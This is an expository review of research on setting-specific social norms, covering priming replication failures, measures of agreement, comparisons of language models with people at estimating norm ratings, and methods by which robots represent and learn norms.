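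The library experiments also belong to a field with a poor record, behaviour priming. Researchers in this field expose people to an idea and look for a change in what they do, usually without the participants noticing the connection. A famous study from 1996 reported that students unwittingly exposed to the stereotype of old age walked more slowly when they left the laboratory. Aarts and Dijksterhuis cited this study in arguing that activating an idea can change behaviour. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral priming*, repeated the 1996 study with a larger sample and automated timing, and found no effect in their first experiment.

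Dijksterhuis's own best-known finding fared no better. In 1998 he and a colleague reported that people did better on a trivia test after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* reported that nine experiments had failed to replicate it. Later, 23 laboratories tested 4,493 people using a procedure based on one from Dijksterhuis's group and found practically no difference.

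Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), an analysis on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, counts 15 tests of the walking effect and similar effects of old-age stereotypes by 2012. Pooling them would have predicted a result for the next study anywhere between a slight reversal and a very large effect. The analysis also found that researchers had published several failures to reproduce the original result as discoveries of moderators, which are conditions an effect depends on. The library studies call for caution for this reason, since their effect appears only with a goal, a strong association or an active tendency to conform. Each condition makes sense, and Aarts and Dijksterhuis predicted the first two from their theory. But an unreliable effect would also appear in some groups and not in others, and researchers can usually find a sensible reason afterwards.

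These failures cast the most doubt on the results for voices and crumbs. Like the walking study, those experiments exposed different people to different ideas and then looked for small changes in their behavior. Replication Index stresses this "between-subject" design in its account of the failures.

The failures have less bearing on the word recognition results, because a picture can make the word "quiet" easier to recognise without changing how anyone speaks. People also very reliably recognise a word faster after a related one, but researchers usually show this by presenting the related word just before the other and comparing each person's responses across many pairs. The library experiment used one picture per person, compared different people, and followed the picture with a task that took at least a minute. An ordinary priming effect would probably have faded by then. A plan to visit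 the library might keep the norm active for longer, which would explain why the plan was necessary, but nobody has tested this directly.

The main results of the three experiments also only narrowly reached statistical significance, with probabilities of about 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02 of a result at least that strong arising by chance. Even if the true effects were as large as the observed ones, each experiment would have had only about a 60 to 65% chance of reaching significance, and the chance of all three doing so would be about one in four. That isn't low enough to be suspicious by itself, but the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones, and an experiment of the same size could easily miss them.

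### Reacting to an act that breaks a norm

The brain-response studies by Salvador and colleagues seem to solve these problems only partly. They used more people and measured the N400, which people can't easily produce on purpose. The 2020 paper describes the response as spontaneous detection of norm violations, but the students had to rate each act, so they were looking for violations all along. Salvador and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking people instead whether an act usually happens indoors or outdoors. If violations still produced a larger N400, that would be much clearer evidence that people notice them without being asked.

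In a 2020 study by Salvador and colleagues, the response to violations was about three times as large in students exposed to flashed social words, such as "friend", as in those exposed to neutral words. Among students exposed to the social words, the stricter they thought American norms were, the larger their responses tended to be (a correlation of 0.46), but there was no reliable relationship among the others. Salvador and colleagues conclude that norms become accessible when a person has the goal of relating to others, much as Aarts and Dijksterhuis think that norms of quiet become accessible when a person plans to visit a library.

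The two sets of studies aren't fully independent support for that idea, because flashing words to give people a goal without their knowledge is itself a form of priming. Salvador and colleagues see their result as evidence that the technique works. In 2020 they also found that students who thought norms were strict rated violations as more serious, whichever words they had seen. The researchers suggest that students in the neutral group retrieved the norm later, when they had to judge the act. So someone who reliably answers a question about a norm correctly may not have had it in mind when the act appeared.

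The N400 studies also have replication problems. A 2015 experiment with 25 Chinese and 25 American participants found that violations produced a larger response in the Chinese group. A 2022 study didn't find a comparable difference between cultures, and neither did Salvador and colleagues in 2025, when they compared Japanese and American students. They did find an effect of violations overall, but students with a larger N400 didn't reliably rate the violations as more serious (the correlations were −0.12 in Japan and 0.01 in the United States). This is another reason to suspect that the N400 mainly reflects surprise.

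Even a perfectly reliable response to violations wouldn't show whether people think of a norm when they enter a place. One of the acts in the 2025 study was singing in a hospital. Visitors can walk through a hospital without thinking about singing and still be startled when somebody starts. The singing itself may make them think of the norm, as the watermelon seems to have done in the mailroom. Since the N400 appears only after the act, it can't show whether the act brought the norm to mind or the norm was active from the moment they came in.

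Someone entering a library needs the norm of speaking quietly to come to mind before they break it. That norm is a prescription, whereas most violations in these studies involve doing something the place prohibits. A strong response to singing in a hospital would fit Malle's account of prohibitions, but it would not be evidence that seeing a place brings its prescriptions to mind.

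## How much people agree

People who enter a library might all think of a norm immediately but each think of a different one. Whether people seem to agree depends a good deal on what researchers count as agreement.

| What researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of people who typed the same norm for a scene, for the five most common prescriptions and permissions | 30–75% |
| Share who said "yes" when shown an act that people had often listed for the scene | 95% for prescriptions, 98% for permissions |
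| Correlation between two groups' average ratings of everyday acts | 0.97–0.99 |

The percentages come from Malle and colleagues' listing task and timed recognition task, and the correlations come from Eriksson and colleagues' 2023 survey of Americans. All three results can be true of the same people, and each can be misleading in a different way.

### Typing the same norm

The listing task tends to make people seem to agree less than they do, because nobody types every norm they know. Suppose everyone in a group holds the same 20 norms for libraries, and each person types six of them at random. Each norm would appear in only 30% of the lists, and two people's lists would have fewer than two norms in common on average.

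People don't pick at random, so they list the most obvious norms more often than chance would predict. But a figure such as 30% still depends on both how many people hold the norm and how many thought of it before they stopped typing, and the listing task alone can't separate the two.

A smaller problem works in the other direction. Each group had only about 20 people, and the researchers picked the five most common norms after counting the answers. Some will have made the top five partly by luck, so a new group would probably list them slightly less often.

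Malle and colleagues call the 30–75% agreement "perhaps still impressive" for an open-ended task. This seems fair, because when people can type anything, two of them will hardly ever type the same norm by chance, whereas two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would match half the time.

### Saying yes to the same norm

When people only had to recognise a norm, nearly all of them accepted it. The yes rates also show how often two strangers would give the same answer. If 95% of people say yes, the chance that two of them both say yes is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that both say no is 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to about 90%. The same calculation gives 96% for permissions. For prohibitions, which had a yes rate of 83%, it gives only 72%. (These are minimum figures, because strangers match more often if the yes rate varies from act to act.)

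However, people can only answer yes or no, so the task doesn't record how sure they are. Someone who thinks it's essential to whisper in a library presses the same key as someone who supposes it would be polite. People accepted about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes, and many of their answers to these, whether yes or no, may have been reluctant.

Leaving out the 17 people who rarely said yes to local acts also made agreement look slightly higher. With them included, the overall yes rate for local acts would have been about 90% instead of 94%.

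The high yes rates also apply only to norms that many people had thought of unprompted, so they don't measure how much people agree about less obvious questions, such as whether people may take a phone call in a library's entrance hall.

### Why averages agree better than people do

Eriksson and colleagues split their participants into two groups in four different ways and compared the groups' average ratings of the 37 acts. The correlation was 0.98 between men and women, 0.98 between people above and below 40, 0.99 between those with and without a degree, and 0.97 between liberals and conservatives. Individual Americans could still disagree substantially about everyday behaviour, because group averages can match almost perfectly even when the people within each group differ.

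If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, the average ratings of two separate groups of 100 people would correlate at about 0.98. Each person's rating can be treated as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a private part that differs from person to person. With a correlation of 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance and the private part for the other 70%. Averaging 100 people's ratings leaves the shared part unchanged, but the private parts largely cancel out, because some people are stricter than most about an act and others more lenient. The private variance falls from 0.7 to 0.7/100, or 0.007. The shared part then makes up 0.3/0.307, or about 0.98, of the variance in each group's average, and this proportion is the expected correlation between the two averages.

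The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If individuals' ratings correlate at *r*, the average ratings of two groups of *k* people correlate at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| People in each average | Correlation between averages if individuals correlate at 0.3 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

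*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* gives a real example of this gap. People rated the beauty of a set of images, and the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves. The two halves' averages correlated at 0.976, but two individual participants' ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average.

The problem is well known in research on first impressions of faces, where agreement is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticise this measure because it rises with the number of raters even if any two of them agree no more than before. One alternative is to average the correlations between every pair of raters' ratings. Another is to correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

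Kramer and colleagues also had people rate the same faces twice. When two people's ratings differ, one of them may just have answered carelessly, but someone who gives the same unusual answer both times probably means it. For attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance, people's stable personal standards explained about as much of the variation in ratings as shared standards did.

Nobody seems to have done the same for everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues came close when a mistake in their survey led 30 people to rate the same behavior, praying audibly, twice. They left out the second ratings, which was reasonable for their purposes, but those ratings could have given a first idea of how consistent individuals are.

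About 120 people rated each act in the 2023 survey, so an even split puts about 60 in each group. With groups of that size, a correlation of 0.97 between groups requires a correlation of only about 0.35 between individuals' ratings, and 0.99 requires about 0.62. The correlations between individuals may be higher than that, but the group results don't require people to agree closely. They do show that disagreements about these acts rarely follow sex, age, education or politics. For example, a liberal and a conservative may well disagree about chewing gum, but probably not much more than two liberals would.

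These correlations are limited evidence of agreement for other reasons too. The 37 acts range from fighting to drinking water, and it's easy to agree on which of those is worse. Correlations also don't measure differences in overall strictness, so lowering every conservative rating by two points would leave the correlation between conservatives and liberals unchanged. And each rating is an average over 15 situations, so two groups could give flirting the same rating even if one objects to it in bars and the other on buses.

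### How far individuals are from the average

Ratings of an act in a specific situation give more information about individuals. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling and colleagues went back to the same 555 Americans and examined all 555 pairings of an act and a situation, such as crying on a bus.

The researchers don't report how much people differed over each pairing, but it can be worked out. The median standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers knew each average rating, was 0.32. Multiplying it by the square root of about 40, the number of ratings per pairing, gives a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale from 0 to 9. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average.

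Agreement varied widely between pairings. The smallest standard error was 0.04, so practically everyone gave the same rating. The largest was 0.53, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4. Ratings chosen at random from 0 to 9 would have a standard deviation of only 2.9, so the answers for that pairing must have clustered at both ends of the scale. An average near the middle can therefore mean either that everyone is lukewarm about an act or that half of the people think it's perfectly fine and the other half think it's outrageous.

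Some of this disagreement may arise because people interpret the question differently. If asked about reading in church, one person could picture a hymn book and another a novel, and they could give opposite ratings without disagreeing about any norm. The average rating was 6.43, which suggests that many people pictured a hymn book.

### Comparing people with language models

The study mainly aimed to test whether language models know these norms. Strimling and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average American rating for each pairing to two decimal places, repeated this five times, and averaged the answers. They then compared each model's typical distance from the human average with each person's.

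| Model | Average error (points) | People it outperformed | People it outperformed when limited to whole numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at putting the pairings in order but worse at giving the right number. Its estimates correlated slightly more strongly with the human averages, explaining 91% of the variance instead of 89%, but they were further from those averages. Correlations don't measure that distance.

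Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, finds the result all the more striking because the right answer is whatever humans say on average, which favours humans. But the test also favours the models in one way, because they were estimating the average while the people were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks it's fine to bring a dog on a date, but knows that most people disagree, would lose points for answering honestly.

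Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they believe the shared norm to be more than their personal preference. That is probably true of many ratings, but people can know a norm and still disagree with it. The researchers accept that it would be fairer to compare people and models on the same task.

An estimate of the average rating can also easily come closer to it than one person's rating does, because averaging removes individual differences in opinion. If the typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average, the mean rating of roughly six people chosen at random would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5. Outperforming nearly every individual is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, though the models have clearly learned a lot about American norms.

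### Guessing what other people think

A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made a fairer comparison by having both 320 people and six language models estimate the earlier survey's average ratings for the same 555 pairings. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

One reason is that people often gave extreme answers, treating an act as simply right or wrong when they were supposed to estimate an average. This can make their estimates much less accurate. If half the population would rate an act 9 and the other half 3, the average is 6, and somebody who answers 9 is off by three points. These people may have assumed that everyone shared their view, or they may have found it hard to think in averages. Either way, a confident answer about what "people" think is weak evidence that people agree.

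The preprint also found that people tended to make different mistakes from one another, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates helped very little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. The 2025 study had already found signs of this. All four of its models rated mumbling at the movies at least two points less appropriate than people did, perhaps because they didn't account for it being the least disturbing way to talk there. Across all the pairings, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. At the average correlation, combining four equally good models would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, whereas combining four people whose errors were unrelated would halve it.

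Since people and models make different mistakes, combining them worked better than using either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found something similar when language models responded to headlines chosen to bring out bias. Simply averaging several models could make their shared bias worse, but mixed crowds of humans and models did better.

People's own views can differ from what they expect others to think. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) collected both answers from 2,046 people, using 4,407 statements. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. For the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed, but everyone asked expected most others to agree. So about one person in nine disagreed and correctly expected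 to be in the minority.

Nguyen and colleagues scored people and models on how often they shared the majority's view and how often they predicted it. More than two thirds of the 35 models scored below the median person. The tests were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for the 555 pairings. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the statements included proverbs and general knowledge instead of judgements about behaviour, many of the models were small or old, and a model lost points for holding an unusual view even if it predicted the majority's correctly. Some majorities were also narrow. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so most of another 21 could easily have disagreed.

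### Predicting a stranger and setting a default

Someone about to answer their phone in a waiting room might want to know how the person next to them will react. The average rating is a reasonable guess, but a typical person's rating is 1.6 points away from it, and for the most divisive acts, almost nobody may give a rating near the average. Knowing how many people would object is more useful. Correlations between groups don't show this, because they would be just as high if most individuals disagreed.

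The number of strangers present also matters. If 5% of people object to phone calls in waiting rooms, the person in the next seat probably won't mind. With 20 people in the room, there is a 64% chance that at least one objects.

Language models may be less helpful for estimating how much people agree than their accuracy with averages suggests, because the two are separate abilities. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell how widely people agree about each statement, by treating a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a population that would say yes. The best correlation with real people was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between samples of people. The test used general statements, so models might do better with norms.

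A stranger's own view also indicates only whether they will mind a behavior. Whether they say anything may depend on what they think everyone else in the room believes, since few people want to complain alone. To predict a complaint, a researcher would need to ask people both what they think and what they believe the others think.

Whoever runs the waiting room needs one rule about phones for everybody and can't satisfy each person's private standards, so averages are much more useful to them. About 40 ratings are enough to estimate the average for a typical pairing of behavior and setting to within roughly 0.6 points. But the ratings have to be about phone calls in waiting rooms specifically.

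An average rating doesn't show whether to forbid an act, since nobody knows which score on a scale from 0 to 9 means that it should be forbidden. Asking directly whether people should be allowed to take calls there gives a clearer answer, and the ratings can then show how strongly people feel. The manager should also compare how strict different groups are, which correlations don't show, and look at disagreement within each group. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that judgements of norms vary within a single country, and they measure the majority's choice separately from the uncertainty around it. If 55% of people would allow phone calls and 45% would forbid them, either rule will go against the wishes of at least 45%, and a separate area for calls might be better than one rule for the whole room.

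When choosing a default, it is also safer to ask people for their own views than for their guesses about what others think. Everyone in the waiting room might be happy to let others take calls but wrongly believe that most people object. A manager who asked them only what most people think would then ban calls even though nobody minds them.

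## How norms tied to settings have been represented and learned for robots

A robot that works in several places needs rules for many acts in each one, and some record of how well supported each rule is. In 2017 Sarathy and colleagues proposed a format for such rules and an algorithm for learning them. They tried the algorithm on people's answers from the timed recognition task.

### Writing a norm down

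In this format, a norm links one or more conditions, which describe the context, to an act or state that is obligatory, forbidden or permitted there. Two numbers between 0 and 1 show how well the evidence supports the norm. The library's norm of silence looks like this, with O standing for "obligatory":

[0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⟹ O state(X, quiet)

The researchers made up five norms to illustrate the format. In one of them, anyone in the library has to be quiet, and the evidence for this is strong.

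| Norm for someone in the library | Interval |
| --- | --- |
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] |

An interval near 0 means there is good evidence that the norm doesn't exist, not that the norm is weak. The fourth row therefore records that people in libraries do not have to talk. In the last row, the evidence points both ways.

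Norms that share the same context conditions and norm type form a "norm frame". The bans on yelling and talking in the library belong to one frame, and the permission to read belongs to another. To check whether an action is allowed in a library, a robot can search only the library's permissions. In the listing task, ten norms of each of three types for eight scenes make 240 norms, which form 24 frames, so the robot would search ten norms instead of 240.

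Frames also make learning more manageable, because the algorithm considers every combination of yes and no across the norms in a frame. Each additional norm doubles the number of combinations, so a frame of six norms has 64 and a frame of 14 has 16,384. If all 240 norms were in a single frame, the number of combinations would have 73 digits.

The grouping has drawbacks, though. A norm belongs to a frame only if its conditions match exactly, so "when someone calls you, answer the phone" and "in a library, don't talk on the phone" are in different frames, but somebody whose phone rings in a library needs both. The algorithm also learns each frame separately, and nothing in it prevents a robot from concluding from some evidence that talking in the library is permitted and from other evidence that it is forbidden.

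### Belief and plausibility

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with incomplete evidence. Unlike ordinary probability, it lets some of the evidence count neither for nor against a claim.

Suppose a robot's software reads a library sign as "Phones allowed". The software reads signs correctly 70% of the time, and otherwise its output is uninformative. Then 0.7 of the robot's evidence supports phones being allowed. The other 0.3 isn't evidence that phones are forbidden, because a misread sign could have said anything.

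The *belief* in a claim is the total evidence that supports it, which is 0.7 here. The *plausibility* of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. Nothing supports the opposite yet, so the plausibility is 1 and the interval from belief to plausibility is [0.7, 1]. If the robot later had 0.5 of its evidence in favour, 0.2 against and 0.3 undecided, the interval would be [0.5, 0.8]. The width of the interval always equals the undecided share of the evidence.

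Dempster-Shafer theory can distinguish ignorance from disagreement because it represents belief in a norm as an interval. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that half the people in a library object to phone calls, or that the robot has no idea what anyone there thinks. As intervals, complete ignorance is [0, 1], while solid evidence of an even split is close to [0.5, 0.5]. The robot should gather more evidence if it is ignorant. If it already has solid evidence that people are split, more evidence won't help, and someone has to decide what the robot should do.

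### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm takes its evidence from sources, such as a visitor, a librarian or a sign. Each source supports a norm (1), contradicts it (0) or gives no information about it. Sources can have different weights, so a robot could rely more on a librarian than on a child. In the researchers' test, each participant was one source, and all sources had equal weight.

For a single frame, learning works as follows:

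1. Every norm starts at [0, 1], because the robot has no evidence yet.
2. The algorithm takes one person's answers for all the acts in the frame.
3. For each norm, it works out the belief and plausibility that this person's answers alone would justify. These are called the conditional belief and plausibility.
4. It mixes them with the previous values. The new belief is *p*₁ × the old belief + *p*₂ × the conditional belief, and the new plausibility is calculated in the same way. The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the old evidence and the new answer count.
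5. It repeats this for the next person. The values after the last person are the norm's interval.

In step 3, both conditional values are 1 if a person answered yes and 0 if they answered no. A yes gives 1 for both because it rules out the norm being false in that person's view.

Sarathy and colleagues don't report the weights they used, so this example always gives the old evidence a weight of 0.9 and the new answer a weight of 0.1. If the first person says yes, the belief becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the plausibility becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. If the second person says no, the belief becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the plausibility becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

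| Answers so far | Interval | Width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Yes | [0.1, 1] | 0.9 |
| Yes, no | [0.09, 0.9] | 0.81 |
| Yes, yes | [0.19, 1] | 0.81 |
| 30 yeses | [0.96, 1] | 0.04 |
| 30 answers, alternating yes and no | [0.45, 0.50] | 0.04 |
| 15 yeses, then 15 noes | [0.16, 0.21] | 0.04 |
| 15 noes, then 15 yeses | [0.79, 0.84] | 0.04 |

Each answer multiplies both ends of the interval by 0.9 and then adds the same amount to both, so the width after *n* answers is 0.9 to the power *n*. Thirty people who all say yes produce the same width as thirty who are evenly split. In this illustration, the width shows how much evidence there is, and agreement affects only the interval's position.

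The last three rows show a drawback of constant weights. In each, half the people said yes, yet the intervals are far apart because the most recent answers count most. The last seven of the 30 answers have more influence than the first 23 combined. This weighting could be useful if norms were changing, but a robot that happened to meet the strict visitors last would conclude that the library was strict.

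Weights that shrink with each answer would solve this. If the first answer had a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on, every answer would count equally, regardless of order. The width after 30 answers would be 1/31, or about 0.03, and it still wouldn't depend on how much the answers agreed.

### What the interval is supposed to mean

In one passage, Sarathy and colleagues interpret the interval in the same way. They write that its width indicates the amount of support, which may vary with the number of people asked, and that its centre should correspond to how far people agree. Elsewhere they are less consistent, saying that the interval reflects the "quality and consistency" of the evidence and that the uncertainty left after learning reflects people's imperfect agreement. With yes-or-no answers, the width can't reflect imperfect agreement.

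Their made-up library norms have a similar problem. They call the interval for "talking is obligatory" tight and the one for "talking is forbidden" wider, but [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.6] are both 0.3 wide. The second looks less certain because it is closer to the middle.

If a robot asked for help only when an interval was wide, then after enough answers it would stop asking about phone calls in the library, even if half the people there objected to them. To decide when to ask, it would also need to check where the interval lies.

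The centre also needs some care, because it starts at 0.5 and moves only gradually towards the share of people who said yes. After three yeses in the illustration, the interval is [0.27, 1] and its centre is 0.64, although everyone has agreed so far. Dividing the belief by 1 minus the width removes this effect. Here that gives 0.271/0.271, or 1, which is the actual share of yeses. (When the weights are constant, it gives an average in which later answers count more.)

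### The test with a library and a jogging path

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on answers from 30 people per scene about whether acts were allowed. They chose six acts for the library and six for the jogging path, with four acts common to both: running, sitting, walking and washing hands. Running was the clearest contrast, since people allowed it on the path but not in the library. A program that learned only whether running is generally acceptable would have been wrong about at least one of the two places.

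The program went through the 30 people's answers once, in a fixed order. Its intervals were wide at first, then narrowed and moved towards the proportion of people who had said yes, which the researchers hadn't given it. The researchers also ran it through the data repeatedly in random orders and got much the same results, so order seems to matter little, at least for these answers.

The test shows that the algorithm can summarise people's answers while keeping different values for the same act in different places. This is a modest achievement, because the researchers told the algorithm which scene each answer was about, and it learned a separate frame for each scene. Counting the yeses and noes for each scene would have led to the same conclusions about running. The researchers didn't compare the algorithm with a simple count, or check how well it predicted the answers of people it hadn't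 learned from.

The program also had much cleaner evidence than a robot would. Sarathy and colleagues describe a newcomer who learns a library's norms by watching people read, whisper and, in one case, eat in an armchair despite a sign forbidding food. They suggest counting an observed act as support for the norm that permits it. By that rule, the person's eating counts as evidence that eating is allowed, and only the sign counts against it.

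Watching people also provides very little direct evidence that an act is forbidden. If nobody shouts in a library, shouting may be forbidden, or people may simply not want to shout. The participants, however, answered explicitly about every act, including those they would never see in a library.

### A robot that is unsure where it is

The program in the first test always had the correct scene for each answer. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle studied learning without that certainty. They simulated two agents that move from a library into a boardroom and learn what is permitted in each. One agent always has its correct location, while the other's location is uncertain near the doorway, so it counts what it observes there as evidence about both rooms, to differing degrees. The data again came from people's answers in the timed recognition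 task.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent that knows where it is | Agent that is unsure at the doorway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

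The unsure agent mixed up the norms of the two rooms. It was too permissive about talking in the library because everyone allowed talking in the boardroom, and too strict about walking in the library because few people allowed walking in the boardroom. It also produced an interval for drinking in the library, although the library data included no answers about drinking.

It also had narrower intervals in all four rows with data, because it had counted the observations at the doorway twice. The researchers had predicted this narrowing, but they had also expected an agent that was less sure of its context to be less certain about the norms. These predictions seem to conflict if the width measures certainty. For the agent that knew where it was, the actual share of yeses fell inside the interval for all ten permissions with data, compared with only four for the other agent. A robot that gets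 its location wrong can therefore be both less accurate and more confident about the norms.

Sarathy and colleagues suggest that such an agent could compare its intervals with what people in general think, and correct its norms or get better at recognising contexts. They also suggest counting two agents as agreeing if their intervals overlap. But the agents' intervals for talking in the library overlap between 0.57 and 0.64, so this check would have missed one of the clearest errors. Comparing the intervals' centres, which they offer as an alternative, would have worked better.

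The results for the first agent also confirm that the width of an interval doesn't reflect agreement. All ten of its intervals with data were between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, whether 32% of people had said yes or 100%. With 30 answers, a constant weight of about 0.03 on each new answer would produce this width. Everyone agreed that reading is allowed in the library, but the agent's interval for it was [0.63, 1.0], so a robot that required a belief of 0.9 before acting would not have read there.

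### Teaching a robot by correcting it

A robot that learns only by watching will make mistakes like these, and will rarely see anyone break a prohibition. Malle and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to begin with norms that researchers have already collected from people, for instance with the listing task. For a robot that assists nurses, they would add training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. People then improve this "starting norm base" by correcting the robot.

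Unlike the 2017 format, the 2020 format records which community a norm belongs to and how widely people follow it. It also replaces the three separate norm types with a scale of how strongly people demand or forbid an act, from −1 for the strictest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to 1 for the strictest prescriptions. Neither the 2017 intervals nor the yes-or-no answers behind them show how much people care about a norm.

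The scale lets a robot weigh norms against each other. For example, it could break a mild prohibition against lying to follow a strong prescription to save someone's life. Malle and colleagues would put efficiency on the same scale, perhaps as a mild prescription of 0.3, so that being polite could outweigh saving a few seconds. The robot would lose points for breaking norms but gain none for keeping them, because otherwise it could keep earning points just for not crashing into things.

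In one proposal, a robot's norm base is a cube, with contexts along one side, acts along another and strength of demand along the third. The norms for a patient's room form one slice, and the robot treats any act without an entry in that slice as irrelevant there. The robot would start with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a nurses' break room, which software could recognise from photographs or video. It would then learn variants of these contexts. For example, the robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer when the patient asks a question.

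In the Norm-Learning Game, a person gives the robot a context and a task, such as delivering medication from the front desk. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the person corrects them, for example by pointing out that the robot has mistaken the context, left out a norm, or given a norm the wrong strength. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot can make mistakes without harming anyone, which is particularly useful for teaching prohibitions.

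In the first version of the game, the teacher supplies the starting context, as the researchers did in the 2017 test. Malle and colleagues planned to have the robot recognise contexts itself later. They had not run a full test when they published the method.

### Later systems

Members of the Brown group later compared ways of teaching. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent to cross a grid of 50 coloured squares to a goal without entering prohibited ones. Simulated teachers either told the agent the right move or scored the move it had made. A mixture of about 70% instruction and 30% scoring seemed to work best. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more scoring tended to help the agent reach the goal.

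This agent learned how rewarding each colour was, without any explicit list of norms. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* describes a whole set of context-specific norms as a single reward function. This makes it easier to combine different styles of teaching, but harder for a robot to explain which norm it was following. The grid had only one context, and Hsiung and colleagues left environments with many context-specific norms to future work.

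In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little had an agent learn explicit norms by watching others shop in a simulated supermarket. If everyone it observed did the same thing in a given situation, the agent treated that act as obligatory. If they did different things, it treated each of those acts as permitted. It treated everything it hadn't seen as forbidden. For the task of fetching a basket, it found a single obligatory act in 278 of the 349 positions it had to consider. It then learned the task much faster than an ordinary learning program, without breaking any norms.

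This rule is much cruder than the 2017 intervals. It makes an act obligatory after one observation and optional after one exception, so a single shoplifter among the demonstrators could make paying optional. The researchers avoid this by assuming that everyone the agent watches follows the norms. They also acknowledge that an "obligatory" act may just be the best way to do something. For example, turning left at the shelves is on the shortest route to the baskets, but nobody requires it. What the agent learned also depended on the shop's layout, and Scheutz and Little say it would not transfer easily to a different supermarket.

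The agent compared two complete shopping trips and did learn some rules that don't mention positions: get a basket, put items in it, pay, and leave. These rules look much more like the prescriptions people typed in the listing task, though leaving is more a step in shopping than a norm.

Robots can also use norms to understand instructions. In *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz programmed a physical robot to work out which mug someone means by "the mug". Its rules take into account the act, the object, the setting and the task. With one clean and one dirty mug on a dining table, the robot picks the clean one if it is serving and the dirty one if it is cleaning up. The room is the same in both cases, so a norm tied only to dining rooms wouldn't be enough to determine which mug to pick.

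The researchers wrote these rules by hand, but first checked with 54 people that the task changes how people understand such a request. In a picture of a kitchen, 81% expected someone cleaning to take a dirty mug, and 89% expected someone cooking to take a clean one.

People agreed less in a larger study of written scenes. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 scenes and kept the 51 in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, the share of answers naming only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65% across norms. Many of the other answers named it along with something else.

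They used these scenes to generate 9,000 more and tested whether language models could choose the right object. The strongest models they tested were inconsistent, especially when a norm was unstated or conflicted with another, although newer models may do better. Some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable, since the test counted only one object as correct even in scenes where many people had chosen more than one.

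## What a robot should use to look up norms

A robot may have thousands of norms in memory, but only a few matter at any moment. The information it uses to find those few is its lookup key. The setting is the obvious key, and norm frames rely on it, but a robot could also look up norms by the act it is about to perform. Or it could do without stored norms and instead work out the effects of the act or describe the case to a language model.

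### What human norms demand of a robot

In their 2019 paper on artificial agents, Malle and colleagues argue that a robot in a human community has to follow that community's norms, so engineers should start from how norms work in people. They name six properties. Norms come in several types, apply in particular contexts, are prevalent in a community, vary in how strongly they demand something, can conflict, and are organised in some way in memory. Each property creates a requirement for the robot, such as recognising the context or weighing one norm against another.

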